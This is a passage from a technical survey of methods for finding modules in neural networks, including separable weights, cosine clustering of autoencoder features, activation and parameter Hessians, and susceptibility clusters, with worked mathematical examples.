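The language models showed little or no specialisation. In Gemma fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the groups did not specialise in particular categories of question in either the separable or the ordinary version, and the separable version performed worse. For about 80% of samples, no single group in the separable GPT-2 model could make the correct prediction, a much higher share than in the ordinary model. Another GPT-2 result is hard to use as evidence because the paper's main text and appendix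 give opposite interpretations of the same plot. According to the main text, only one or two of the separable model's groups could handle most samples alone, but according to the appendix, three groups often could.

Separation did produce smaller circuits, which are easier to study even if the groups themselves have no distinct function. When Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that a CIFAR-10 class did not need, the circuits left in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the separable one.

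*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) repeated the comparison on 100 ImageNet classes with four groups of neurons. The mutual information between an image's class and the group that responded most strongly to the image was 0.036 after ordinary training and 0.049 after training for separable weights. It would be zero if the group were unrelated to the class, and its maximum with four groups is 1.39.

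Their own method raised it to 0.649 without restricting the weights, so specialisation does not require separate weights. The method passes each image only through the group that responds most strongly, and rewards the network for choosing clearly between groups while using them all equally. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary training.

An ablation test was more favourable to separable weights. In one layer of the separable network, removing a group reduced accuracy by 37 percentage points on the classes that mainly used it and by 16 points on the rest. In the ordinary network, the reductions were 32 and 22 points. But the separable network's groups divided the classes very unevenly, with two or three groups handling most of them.

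### Sparse connections without separate functions

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) studied the gap between connections and functions in a network small enough to control precisely. The network had two densely connected halves of 100 neurons each, and each half saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The halves could solve this by exchanging a single bit indicating whether a digit was odd or even, and each could then specialise in recognising its own digit.

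Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of possible connections between the halves. They calculated the modularity score Q, which compares the connections inside the halves with the number expected by chance:

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Q is 0 when every neuron connects to every other, and approaches 0.5 as the connections between the halves disappear.

They measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small output layer to see which digits each half could identify, located the 5% of weights most useful for recognising each digit, and checked how much each half's activity depended on each digit. At Q = 0.35, all three measures showed little or no specialisation. The retraining and activity measures showed it only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of possible connections present. The weight measure rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4.

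A likely reason is that a few connections can carry a lot of information. Four yes-or-no signals are enough to distinguish ten digits, and at Q = 0.35 there are almost 1,800 connections in each direction. Each half can therefore receive far more than the one bit it needs and help recognise both digits.

The groups in the 2020 experiments were much less separate than the halves of a network at Q = 0.35, where about 15% of all connections run between the halves. In the pruned image classifiers, an average of 43% to 52% of a group's connection weight went outside the group. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts connections and the second adds up weights. Still, a network can have far clearer groups than those classifiers and show almost no division of labour.

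Later experiments led to the same conclusion. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that specialisation emerged only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mainly when the network's resources were tightly limited. The degree of specialisation also changed over time.

### The choice of basis

Any measure of connection strength also depends on which components count as the nodes of the graph. For example, a linear network might have two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Input 1 feeds hidden neuron 1, which feeds output 1, and input 2 feeds hidden neuron 2, which feeds output 2. These weights are all 1 and the others are 0, so the graph has two groups with no connections between them.

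Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate:

- hidden 1 = 0.71 × input 1 − 0.71 × input 2
- hidden 2 = 0.71 × input 1 + 0.71 × input 2
- output 1 = 0.71 × hidden 1 + 0.71 × hidden 2
- output 2 = −0.71 × hidden 1 + 0.71 × hidden 2

Substituting the first two lines into the last two shows that output 1 still equals input 1 and output 2 still equals input 2, apart from rounding. But every weight now has an absolute value of 0.71, and the graph has no groups. The network computes the same function in a different *basis*, meaning that its hidden layer has different axes.

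In an MLP, such a rotation would change the output because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Neurons are therefore a natural choice of axes, but they may not be the right units. A neuron that helps represent three concepts, as in the earlier example of superposition, can have strong connections to three otherwise unrelated parts of the network. Rescaling a neuron's weights, as described earlier, can still change the graph without changing the output.

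The residual stream has no such nonlinear function. If we ignore normalisation steps, a researcher could rotate its axes and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the model does. Groups of residual-stream coordinates may therefore reflect the choice of axes more than the model. The same applies to groups based on correlations, since rotating the axes changes which coordinates vary together.

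### Cosine similarity between directions

Comparing learned directions avoids part of this problem. The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two feature directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Rotating the whole space preserves the angle between them, so their cosine stays the same, but stretching the space along one axis can change it. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

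In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used cosine similarity to look for concepts that need more than one dimension. They expected a sparse autoencoder to represent such a concept with several features that have similar decoder directions, so clustering the directions would group those features together.

They clustered features from GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B with different methods. For GPT-2 small, they applied spectral clustering to about 25,000 features from layer 7, using the angles between feature directions, and obtained 1,000 clusters. Mistral 7B had 65,536 features per autoencoder, too many to cluster this way easily, so they linked each feature to the two with the most similar directions, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and took the connected components as clusters. This gave about 2,700 clusters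 in layer 8.

The 0.5 cut-off is far above chance, since two random directions in Mistral's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. With a much lower cut-off, nearly all features merged into one cluster, and with a much higher one, almost every feature formed its own cluster. The weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range of cut-offs in between.

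To examine a cluster, Engels and colleagues rebuilt the model's activations using only the features in that cluster, skipping tokens where none of them fired. They then projected the results onto planes that captured much of the variation. For GPT-2, they scored each plane in two ways:

- The *separability index* is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates, over all rotations of the plane. A low value means the concept may be two independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude.
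- The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fall within a narrow band around some line. A high value suggests separate features that are not active together, such as one for each breed of dog.

A good candidate has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Engels and colleagues averaged each index over the planes and ranked the clusters by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. Three clusters they had already picked out by eye, for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000.

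In GPT-2, the points for days of the week, months and years each formed a circle in calendar order. The Mistral clusters contained circles for days of the week and months, and some intermediate values fell where expected, with *weekend* between Saturday and Sunday and *winter* between December and January. Such clear cases were rare among the clusters that Engels and colleagues inspected, about 500 in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral. In Mistral, they found no other obviously interesting cluster that clearly needed more than one dimension.

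They also tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday problems correctly. They moved its internal representation of the starting day to another day's position on a circle fitted to these prompts, and replaced the rest of the activation at that token with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that used the new starting day.

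The plane found by clustering worked nearly as well. In layer 8, it made the model favour the new answer over the original by an average of 2.01 logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), compared with 2.58 for the circle fitted to that layer. When both were applied to layer 6 without refitting, the plane still gave a margin of 2.32, while the circle had almost no effect. This is good evidence that Mistral uses the plane. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so a clear geometric pattern does not show that a model can use it for a particular task.

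### Why weekday features rarely fire together

Two features could describe every point on the weekday circle, but both would have to be active for almost every day. Training a sparse autoencoder penalizes each active feature, so the loss is lower if it learns many features, each covering a small part of the circle. Engels and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from an artificial circle. An autoencoder with two features used both on every point, while one with ten spread them around the circle and used only some of them at a time.

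The shape of the weekday representation also helps to explain why the directions are close. Engels and colleagues describe it as closer to a cone than a flat circle, because the days share a common component. Without that component, seven directions spaced evenly around a circle would have a cosine of 0.62 for neighbouring days and −0.90 for days three steps apart. If the component were twice as long as the circular part, these cosines would be 0.92 and 0.62. The Mistral method could also join distant days through a chain of neighbours.

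A token such as *Tuesday* sits at one point on the circle, so it should activate the features near that point and not those for Friday. A correlation or Jaccard score over single tokens would then treat the *Tuesday* and *Friday* features as unrelated, even though their directions show a connection. The two measures agree better over longer stretches of text, since a timetable or a diary names many days. This is consistent with *The Geometry of Concepts*, which found a link between direction and co-activation using blocks of 256 tokens.

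Conversely, a feature for Mondays and a feature for the first word of a sentence can fire on the same token even though their directions are at right angles. Engels and colleagues suggest combining cosine and Jaccard similarity, for example by taking whichever is higher. This would keep both kinds of connection, but also the false matches from each measure.

The artificial circle also shows why the individual features may matter less than the cluster. Ten features can cover a circle equally well from many starting positions, so two training runs could produce different feature directions in the same plane.

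### Features related by a symmetry

Features can also perform the same operation on different versions of an input and still have dissimilar directions. For instance, image classifiers contain families of curve detectors, each responding to curves at a different angle. Detectors for very different angles need not have similar directions, so ordinary cosine similarity may separate members of the same family.

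*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) accounts for rotations and reflections when comparing features. Gorton studied an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, using 32 versions of each image: 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip. She trained a modified sparse autoencoder to predict the activations for all 32 versions from those for the original image. Each learned feature therefore has a direction made of 32 blocks, one for each version.

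Rotating the image corresponds to moving these blocks around. To compare two features, Gorton tried every rotation and flip g and kept the highest cosine:

S(i, j) = max_g cos(f_i, g(f_j))

With four rotations and a single number in each block, one curve detector might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and another (0, 0, 1, 0). Their ordinary cosine is 0. Shifting the second by two places gives (1, 0, 0, 0), so their similarity under this measure is 1.

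On a two-dimensional map based on this measure, features formed distinct clusters that largely matched families earlier researchers had identified by hand. The families were much less distinct on a map that used ordinary sparse autoencoder features and plain cosine similarity. The blocks also show the symmetry of a single feature. A line detector's blocks repeat after a 180-degree rotation, because a line then looks the same, while a curve detector's blocks repeat only after a full turn.

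The two maps come from differently trained dictionaries, so part of the improvement may come from the training rather than the similarity measure. Taking the highest of 32 cosines also raises the score of unrelated features, so a cut-off suited to ordinary cosine would admit too many pairs. If those cosines behaved like independent random values around zero, the highest would average about two standard deviations above zero. The method also requires the researcher to know the symmetry in advance, which is easier for rotated images than for most of what a language model represents.

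## Similarity from effects on the loss: gradients and the Hessian

Two units can have similar activations or be strongly connected without affecting the same predictions. A more direct approach is to change units slightly and measure the effect on the output or on the loss, the error score that training reduces. Lange and colleagues call such measures *downstream*.

One of their measures follows a 2007 proposal by the engineer Hod Lipson. He suggested measuring how strongly a system's function depends on a part, and then how much that dependence changes with things outside the part. The less it changes, the more modular the part is. On this view, two parts belong together if the effect of one depends on the state of the other.

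### Interaction as a second derivative

Let L be the loss on one input, and h₁ and h₂ the activations of two units. The derivative ∂L/∂h₁ measures the effect of a small change in h₁ on the loss. Differentiating it with respect to h₂ gives the *mixed second derivative* ∂²L/∂h₁∂h₂, which measures how that effect changes as h₂ changes.

If L = 3h₁ + h₂², unit 1's effect is 3 whatever the value of h₂, so the mixed derivative is 0. If L = h₁h₂, unit 1's effect equals h₂, and the mixed derivative is 1.

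Ablation can measure the same thing with larger changes:

interaction = L(both changed) − L(only 1 changed) − L(only 2 changed) + L(neither changed)

This is zero if the two effects add up. For small changes δ₁ and δ₂, it is approximately δ₁δ₂ times the mixed derivative. The six neurons for words after *an* interact strongly in this sense, because removing one hardly mattered but removing all six did.

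The *Hessian* is the table of second derivatives for every pair of variables. Those variables can be activations or weights, which gives two very different tables:

- The *activation Hessian* has a row and a column for each unit. For a layer of 64 neurons, it has 4,096 entries.
- The *parameter Hessian* has a row and a column for each weight. The small digit classifiers that Lange and colleagues trained have about 55,000 weights and biases, so their parameter Hessians have about 3 billion entries.

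Only the activation Hessian directly compares units. Lange and colleagues average it over K test inputs and take absolute values:

S_ij = | (1/K) Σ_k ∂²L_k / ∂h_i ∂h_j |

### What the activation Hessian measures

A unit affects the loss only through the network's outputs, so the chain rule can separate the two steps. Let y_a be output a, which in a classifier is the logit for class a. The first derivative is

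∂L/∂h_i = Σ_a (∂L/∂y_a) (∂y_a/∂h_i)

Both factors can depend on h_j, so the second derivative has two terms:

∂²L/∂h_i∂h_j = Σ_a Σ_b (∂y_a/∂h_i) (∂²L/∂y_a∂y_b) (∂y_b/∂h_j) + Σ_a (∂L/∂y_a) (∂²y_a/∂h_i∂h_j)

Let J be the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives J_ai = ∂y_a/∂h_i, and let M be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then the first term is JᵀMJ.

The second term depends on how the outputs curve as the activations change. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. If the later layers consist of these neurons, the outputs are piecewise linear in the activations, bending only where a neuron switches on or off. The second term is therefore zero almost everywhere, leaving only JᵀMJ.

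M depends on the loss. Classifiers and language models mostly use softmax cross-entropy, which converts logits into probabilities p_a = exp(y_a) / Σ_b exp(y_b) and takes −log p for the correct answer. Its first derivative is p_a − t_a, where t_a is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Differentiating again gives

M = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The diagonal entries are p_a(1 − p_a) and the off-diagonal entries are −p_a p_b. The correct answer no longer appears in these entries, so in a ReLU network this measure depends on what the model predicts but not on whether the prediction is right.

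Substituting M into the first term gives

H_ij = Σ_a p_a J_ai J_aj − (Σ_a p_a J_ai)(Σ_a p_a J_aj)

This is the covariance of the two units' effects on the logits across the possible answers, weighted by each answer's probability. Two units score high if they favour the same likely answers. They also score high if they favour opposite answers, because the measure uses absolute values.

With two classes, the formula reduces to H_ij = p(1 − p) d_i d_j, where d_i is unit i's effect on the difference between the two logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so an input at p = 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.99. Suppose a classifier gives its preferred class a probability of 0.999 on 980 inputs and 0.5 on the other 20. If the units' effects on the logits are the same size throughout, those 20 inputs supply 84% of the total weight, and the resulting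 groups would mostly reflect how the network handles the 2% of inputs it is least certain about.

### Comparison with output sensitivity

Another downstream measure that Lange and colleagues used, *output sensitivity*, leaves out M:

S_ij = | (1/K) Σ_k Σ_a J_ai J_aj |

The Jacobian here is the one for input k. With a squared-error loss, M is just twice the identity matrix, so in a ReLU network the two measures agree apart from a factor of 2. With cross-entropy they can disagree sharply. Suppose a model considers three answers and gives A and B a probability of almost 0.5 each and C almost none. Each unit below raises the logits listed by 1:

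| Unit 1 raises | Unit 2 raises | Output sensitivity | Activation Hessian (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 0.25 |
| A | B | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | C | 1 | 0 |
| A | A, B and C | 1 | 0 |

The Hessian is unaffected by changes that don't alter the prediction, such as raising the logit of a very unlikely answer or raising every logit equally. It also relates the units for A and B, because both influence the same decision. Under output sensitivity these units are unrelated, but a few inputs on which the model is undecided can't dominate the measure, because it leaves out M.

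Both measures depend on the same Jacobian, which may help explain why much of the agreement Lange and colleagues found between downstream measures was already present in untrained networks.

### Limits of the activation Hessian

Two units can count as interacting just because they add to the same logit. Suppose one neuron responds to *France*, another responds to *capital*, and each independently raises the logit for *Paris*. Their effects on the logit add, but the mixed derivative is still nonzero because the loss is not linear in the logit. Once one neuron has made *Paris* likely, the other reduces the loss by less. This result may be useful for finding units that contribute to the same decision, but it is not evidence that the neurons exchange information or belong to one mechanism.

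The measure can also miss units that depend on each other inside the network. For activations of 0 and 1, a later neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) acts as a logical AND. When both units are 1, setting either to 0 changes the neuron's output from 1 to 0. But for small changes around that point, the output is linear in h₁ and h₂, so its mixed derivative is zero. Only the curvature of the loss then links the two units, as it links two units that add to a logit.

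The missing information would appear in the second term of the chain rule, which vanishes in ReLU networks but not in transformers, because transformers contain smooth activation functions and attention. But each part of this term has a factor of p_a − t_a, which averages to zero over the possible answers if the model's probabilities are correct. The term may therefore contribute little to the average in a well-calibrated model.

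Another problem is that derivatives describe only small changes. Suppose two redundant units each add 5 to the difference between two logits, for a total of 10. The loss is then about 0.00005. Removing one unit raises it to 0.007, and removing both raises it to 0.69, so the interaction measured by ablation is about 0.68. The mixed derivative predicts only 0.001, about 600 times too small, because the model already gives the correct answer a probability near 1, where the loss is nearly flat.

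Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel, because Lange and colleagues take the absolute value after averaging. If two units have a mixed derivative of 0.2 on half the inputs and −0.2 on the other half, their similarity is zero. This could happen if one unit always favours answer A, while the other favours A in some contexts and B in others. Taking absolute values first would prevent this but also let small, inconsistent interactions add up.

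Finally, the scores depend on the scale of the units. The rescaling described earlier, which makes a neuron's activation ten times larger without changing the output, divides its mixed derivatives with other units by ten. Lange and colleagues also tested a normalised version that corrects for this:

Ŝ_ij = S_ij / √(S_ii S_jj)

Suppose S_ii = 4, S_jj = 1 and S_ij = 1, so the normalized similarity is 0.5. If rescaling unit i changes S_ii to 0.04 and S_ij to 0.1, the similarity is still 0.5. The drawback, as with correlation, is that a unit with hardly any effect counts as much as an important one. Lange and colleagues put a small lower limit on the denominator to keep it from reaching zero.

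Normalisation also makes the two-class case less informative, because any two units that affect the logit difference then have a similarity of exactly 1 on any single input. These units can differ only in how their effects vary across inputs.

### Flat directions in weight space

The parameter Hessian compares weights rather than units, so researchers have to infer groups of units from its structure. One possible clue is a direction of zero curvature, a combination of weight changes that barely changes the network's behaviour. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these flat directions are connected to modules.

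They use a *behavioural loss*, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the original network and those of a network with altered weights. Let W_ij be the weight from unit j to neuron i in the next layer, and let z_i be neuron i's total input. A small change in W_ij changes z_i in proportion to h_j, so the effect on output k is (∂y_k/∂z_i) h_j. Apart from a constant factor, the Hessian entry for W_ij and another weight W_i′j′ in the same layer is therefore the average over inputs of

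h_j h_j′ × Σ_k (∂y_k/∂z_i) (∂y_k/∂z_i′)

The first factor in the parameter Hessian measures whether the two upstream source units are active together, and the second measures the output sensitivity of the two downstream receiving neurons. If the two factors vary independently across inputs, the average of their product splits into two much smaller matrices, one for each factor. Bushnaq and colleagues use this approximation and also assume that weights in different layers interact little.

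Flat directions arise whenever either table contains redundancy. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation, each neuron in the next layer can increase its weight on one and decrease its weight on the other by the same amount without changing the output. If the next layer has 100 neurons, there are 100 independent flat directions of this kind. ReLU neurons that are active on the same inputs create more flat directions.

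The argument about modules starts from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models where many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. It predicts that training favours solutions where the weights have more freedom to change without affecting behaviour. If two modules do not interact, changing weights in one cannot restrict this freedom in the other, so their free directions add up. In a connected network, moving along one free direction can remove another. For example, if the loss is L = w₁²w₂², either weight can change alone from (0, 0) without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. Other things being equal, a network of separate modules should therefore have more freedom, and training should favour it.

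Bushnaq and colleagues call this a heuristic argument. It could fail if the task has no good modular solution, or if good non-modular solutions are much more common. It also compares freedom within the modules while holding the connections between them fixed, so it leaves out any freedom those connections might add.

The Hessian alone is not enough for this argument, because in the example every second derivative is zero at (0, 0), just as it would be if both weights could change together. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure how the volume of the low-loss region changes with the loss allowed, which can distinguish the two cases.

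They use this to derive a rule for how much a connection between modules should count. If ε is the loss the researcher is willing to treat as noise, a connection of strength w counts in proportion to log(w/√ε), and connections weaker than √ε count for nothing. With ε = 0.0001, the threshold is 0.01. A connection of strength 1 then counts 2 (using logarithms to base 10) and a connection of strength 0.1 counts 1, so two independent connections of 0.1 link the modules as strongly as a single connection of 1. Under the normalised cut that Filan and colleagues used, the two weak weights would add up to only 0.2, a much weaker link than the single connection.

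High-curvature directions could also be used to test whether two subtasks, A and B, are independent, if a researcher has separate data for each. A weight change along one of A's high-curvature directions will damage A. Removing the part of that change that lies along B's high-curvature directions should protect B, as long as the change is small. If almost nothing remains after this removal, the two subtasks depend on the same directions and the Hessians can't be used to separate them. The researcher must already know which subtasks to look for.

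Parameter decomposition, which splits weights into simpler pieces, grew out of the same line of research. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for directions in which changing the weights affects the loss on some inputs but not on others, without first dividing the data into groups.

### Tests of the local interaction basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) turned these ideas into a practical method that uses first derivatives between neighbouring layers, without computing the full Hessian.

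The method first replaces each layer's axes with the principal components of its activations and drops those with almost no variance. It then rotates the axes again to match the directions that most affect the next layer, and drops those with no effect. It estimates how much each remaining direction influences each direction in the next layer, and takes the root mean square of these estimates across inputs so that positive and negative influences do not cancel. Finally, it uses the Leiden algorithm to search for groups in a graph whose edges are weighted by the logarithms of these influences.

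The first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Such networks typically represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Bushnaq and colleagues expected the frequencies to interact little, so each should form its own module. The groups mostly matched the frequencies in one network, but the researchers had picked it because it was the simplest of the five, and they had tuned the resolution setting of the clustering. The groups in the other four networks were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the method did not find modules reliably.

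They also counted how many connections the networks needed to keep 99.9% accuracy. Compared with principal components, the new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP layer in only three.

The results were better on networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. The new basis needed fewer connections in every layer of all five networks, and one network preserved its accuracy with 25 connections between each pair of layers. The basis also isolated a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles. When Bushnaq and colleagues set this direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This confirms that the direction represents the distinction between animals and vehicles, but it does not test whether a group of directions forms a module.

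The method gave little improvement on the language model GPT-2 small. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. In both bases, removing 80% to 95% of the connections raised the loss by no more than 0.1, and the new basis allowed only slightly more to be removed. The method did better on TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, but Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that in its current form it was not applicable to large language models.

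One possible reason is that the method assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. If language models store many more features than dimensions in superposition, no rotation could give each feature its own axis. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against this method than against the general idea that modules create flat directions.

### Blocks that come from the architecture

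Even a clear block pattern in the parameter Hessian may have nothing to do with modules, since one can appear before any training. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed the Hessian of a randomly initialised network with 8 hidden neurons and 100 output classes, and found 108 blocks along the diagonal.

Each block contained the weights entering one neuron or one output. The pattern therefore showed which weights shared a neuron, something already known from the architecture, and provided no evidence that neurons work together. It also appeared in a network given random numbers as inputs, so it does not require structure in the data.

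The simplest case is a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss. For an input x, the block for the weights of class i is p_i(1 − p_i) xxᵀ, and the block linking classes i and j is −p_i p_j xxᵀ. Before training, each of the C classes has a probability of about 1/C. The ratio between the sizes of the two kinds of block is then

(1/C²) / [(1/C)(1 − 1/C)] = 1/(C − 1)

With two classes the ratio is 1, so there is no block pattern. With 100 classes it is about 0.01, and for a language model that chooses among 128,000 tokens it is below 0.00001.

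Blocks also appear for the weights entering a hidden layer, for a different reason. With a squared-error loss, the block that links hidden neurons i and j contains the factor Σ_c v_ci v_cj, where v_ci is the weight from neuron i to output c. The neurons' own blocks contain Σ_c v_ci² and Σ_c v_cj². If the weights are random, the products in the first sum have mixed signs and largely cancel, while the squares add up. The ratio of the first sum to either sum of squares shrinks as 1/√C, where C is the number of outputs, so it is around 0.1 for 100 outputs. The ratio shrinks at the same rate with a cross-entropy loss.

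These results correct an older explanation. In 2004, Ronan Collobert reported blocks in the Hessian of two-class networks trained with cross-entropy and attributed them to the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks as the predicted probability p approaches 0 or 1. Dong and colleagues point out that with two classes this factor appears in both the diagonal and off-diagonal blocks, so it makes the whole Hessian smaller without making it more block-like.

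With cross-entropy loss, the untrained network's Hessian also had regular stripes linking hidden and output weights, which faded during training. A Hessian that looks cleaner after training is therefore not enough to show that the network has developed modules.

The proofs cover only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation and with random inputs, and the experiments used similarly small networks. But Dong and colleagues cite observations of near-block-diagonal Hessians in larger models, including GPT-2. They also say a large number of classes is enough to produce the pattern but may not be its only cause.

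Trained networks may still contain functional modules. To test for them, a researcher should compare a trained network's Hessian with that of an untrained network of the same architecture, and look for blocks that span several neurons.

### Susceptibility clusters

A related method uses the loss to group tokens in context instead of units. In Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), *Towards Spectroscopy*, the measurements come from many slightly altered copies of a trained model, with weights sampled from the region around the original ones. For each component C, which here is an attention head, and each token y following a context x, the *susceptibility* is

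χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

The covariance is over the sampled weights w. φ_C is a quantity tied to the component, ℓ_xy is the loss on this token, and L is the average loss on all text. The susceptibility is large if changes in the component tend to accompany changes in how well the model predicts this token compared with text in general. Each token in context has a list of susceptibilities, one for each head, and two tokens are similar if their lists are close.

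If the loss is shaped like a simple bowl around the trained weights, such covariances could be estimated from the gradients of the two quantities and the inverse of the parameter Hessian. If the loss is flat in some directions, the Hessian has no inverse, but sampling still works. Sampling is also less local than taking a derivative, because the sampled weights lie some distance from the original ones. Gordon and colleagues relate the method to earlier work by Michaud and colleagues, who clustered tokens by the gradient of the loss on each token.

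They applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, using 780,000 tokens in context from 13 parts of The Pile. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours in a graph and looked for sets with low *conductance*, the share of a set's connections that lead outside it. Each search started from one token and expanded through the graph. They removed each set they found before searching again, and ended with 510 clusters.

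Many clusters grouped tokens by role more than by spelling. An asterisk used for multiplication was in a different cluster from one used for formatting, and the variable names *h*, *u* and *y* shared a cluster when they followed a multiplication sign. In most of the 30 random clusters that Gordon and colleagues checked, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

They then compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features from layers 2 to 4 of a larger model, Pythia-70M. A cluster matched a feature if the feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on the tokens of other, randomly chosen clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature.

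Gordon and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this rate. Several autoencoder features can be active on one token, but their method puts each token in at most one cluster, so a token that fits two patterns may be put in the cluster for one and match a feature for the other. Using different models could also have affected the rate. The matches show that the two methods pick up some of the same patterns in text, but not that the model has a separate part for each pattern.

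The clusters also persisted in larger models. When Gordon and colleagues rebuilt the graph with susceptibilities from Pythia models of 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the original clusters had conductances well below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. Clustering the larger models from scratch gave only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling becomes harder with more parameters. All these models learned from the same text, so the persistence of a cluster may reflect the text as much as how the models process it.

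Each column of the same table belongs to an attention head, so a researcher can learn about units by examining columns instead of rows. Gordon and colleagues describe earlier work that analysed rows and columns together for a model with 3 million parameters. That analysis linked tokens that continue a repeated sequence to the *induction circuit*, a set of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

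## Why response-based and effect-based measures give different groups

Covariance compares how units respond to the input, and the activation Hessian compares how they affect the loss. The two measures can give completely different groups, even in a network with four hidden neurons.

### A four-neuron example

Suppose the input contains two independent signals, a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Neurons 1 and 2 both carry a, and neurons 3 and 4 both carry b. Neurons 1 and 3 feed output 1, neurons 2 and 4 feed output 2, and all the weights are 1:

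- h₁ = a, h₂ = a, h₃ = b, h₄ = b
- y₁ = h₁ + h₃
- y₂ = h₂ + h₄

The covariance matrix is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With targets t₁ and t₂, the squared loss is L = (y₁ − t₁)² + (y₂ − t₂)². Neurons 1 and 3 appear in the same squared term, so their mixed second derivative is 2. Neurons 1 and 2 appear in different terms, so theirs is 0. The full activation Hessian is:

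| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **3** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Covariance gives the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while the Hessian gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each matrix is block-diagonal when the neurons are ordered by its groups. Ablation supports both groupings, since setting neurons 1 and 2 to zero removes signal a from both outputs, and setting neurons 1 and 3 to zero removes output 1 and leaves output 2 intact.

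The groupings can differ because covariance depends on the data and the incoming weights, while the Hessian depends on the loss and the outgoing weights. If neurons 1 and 2 fed output 1 and neurons 3 and 4 fed output 2, the Hessian groups would match the covariance groups, but the covariance matrix would not change.

Requiring similarity on both sides does not settle the matter. If we halve the Hessian so that both matrices have ones on the diagonal, then multiply them entry by entry, we get:

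| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No two neurons are similar in both response and effect, so each ends up in its own group. Averaging the matrices instead links each neuron to two others with a strength of 0.5. Each original grouping cuts two of the four links, so the averaged matrix gives a clustering algorithm no basis for choosing between them.

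### Eight measures on the same networks

Lange and colleagues tested how often such disagreements occur in trained networks. Their eight measures come from three two-way choices. A measure can be upstream or downstream, it can use covariance or gradients, and it can be normalised or not. Without normalisation, the four basic measures are:

| | Covariance type | Gradient type |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream** | Covariance of activations | Input sensitivity |
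| **Downstream** | Activation Hessian | Output sensitivity |

They class the Hessian as a covariance type because it is closely related to the covariance of the loss gradients across inputs. Input sensitivity compares which input values affect each neuron. If x_m is input value m, and the average runs over K inputs, then

S_ij = | (1/K) Σ_k Σ_m (∂h_i/∂x_m)(∂h_j/∂x_m) |

Even the two upstream measures can disagree. If one neuron depends only on one pixel, another depends only on the pixel next to it, and the two pixels always have the same brightness, the neurons have a correlation of 1. But their input-sensitivity similarity is 0, because no single pixel affects both.

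The digit classifiers in the main experiment had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. Lange and colleagues varied one form of regularisation at a time:

- weight decay (an L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights), at nine strengths
- an L1 penalty (on the absolute values of the weights), at seven strengths
- dropout, at 14 probabilities from 0.05 to 0.7

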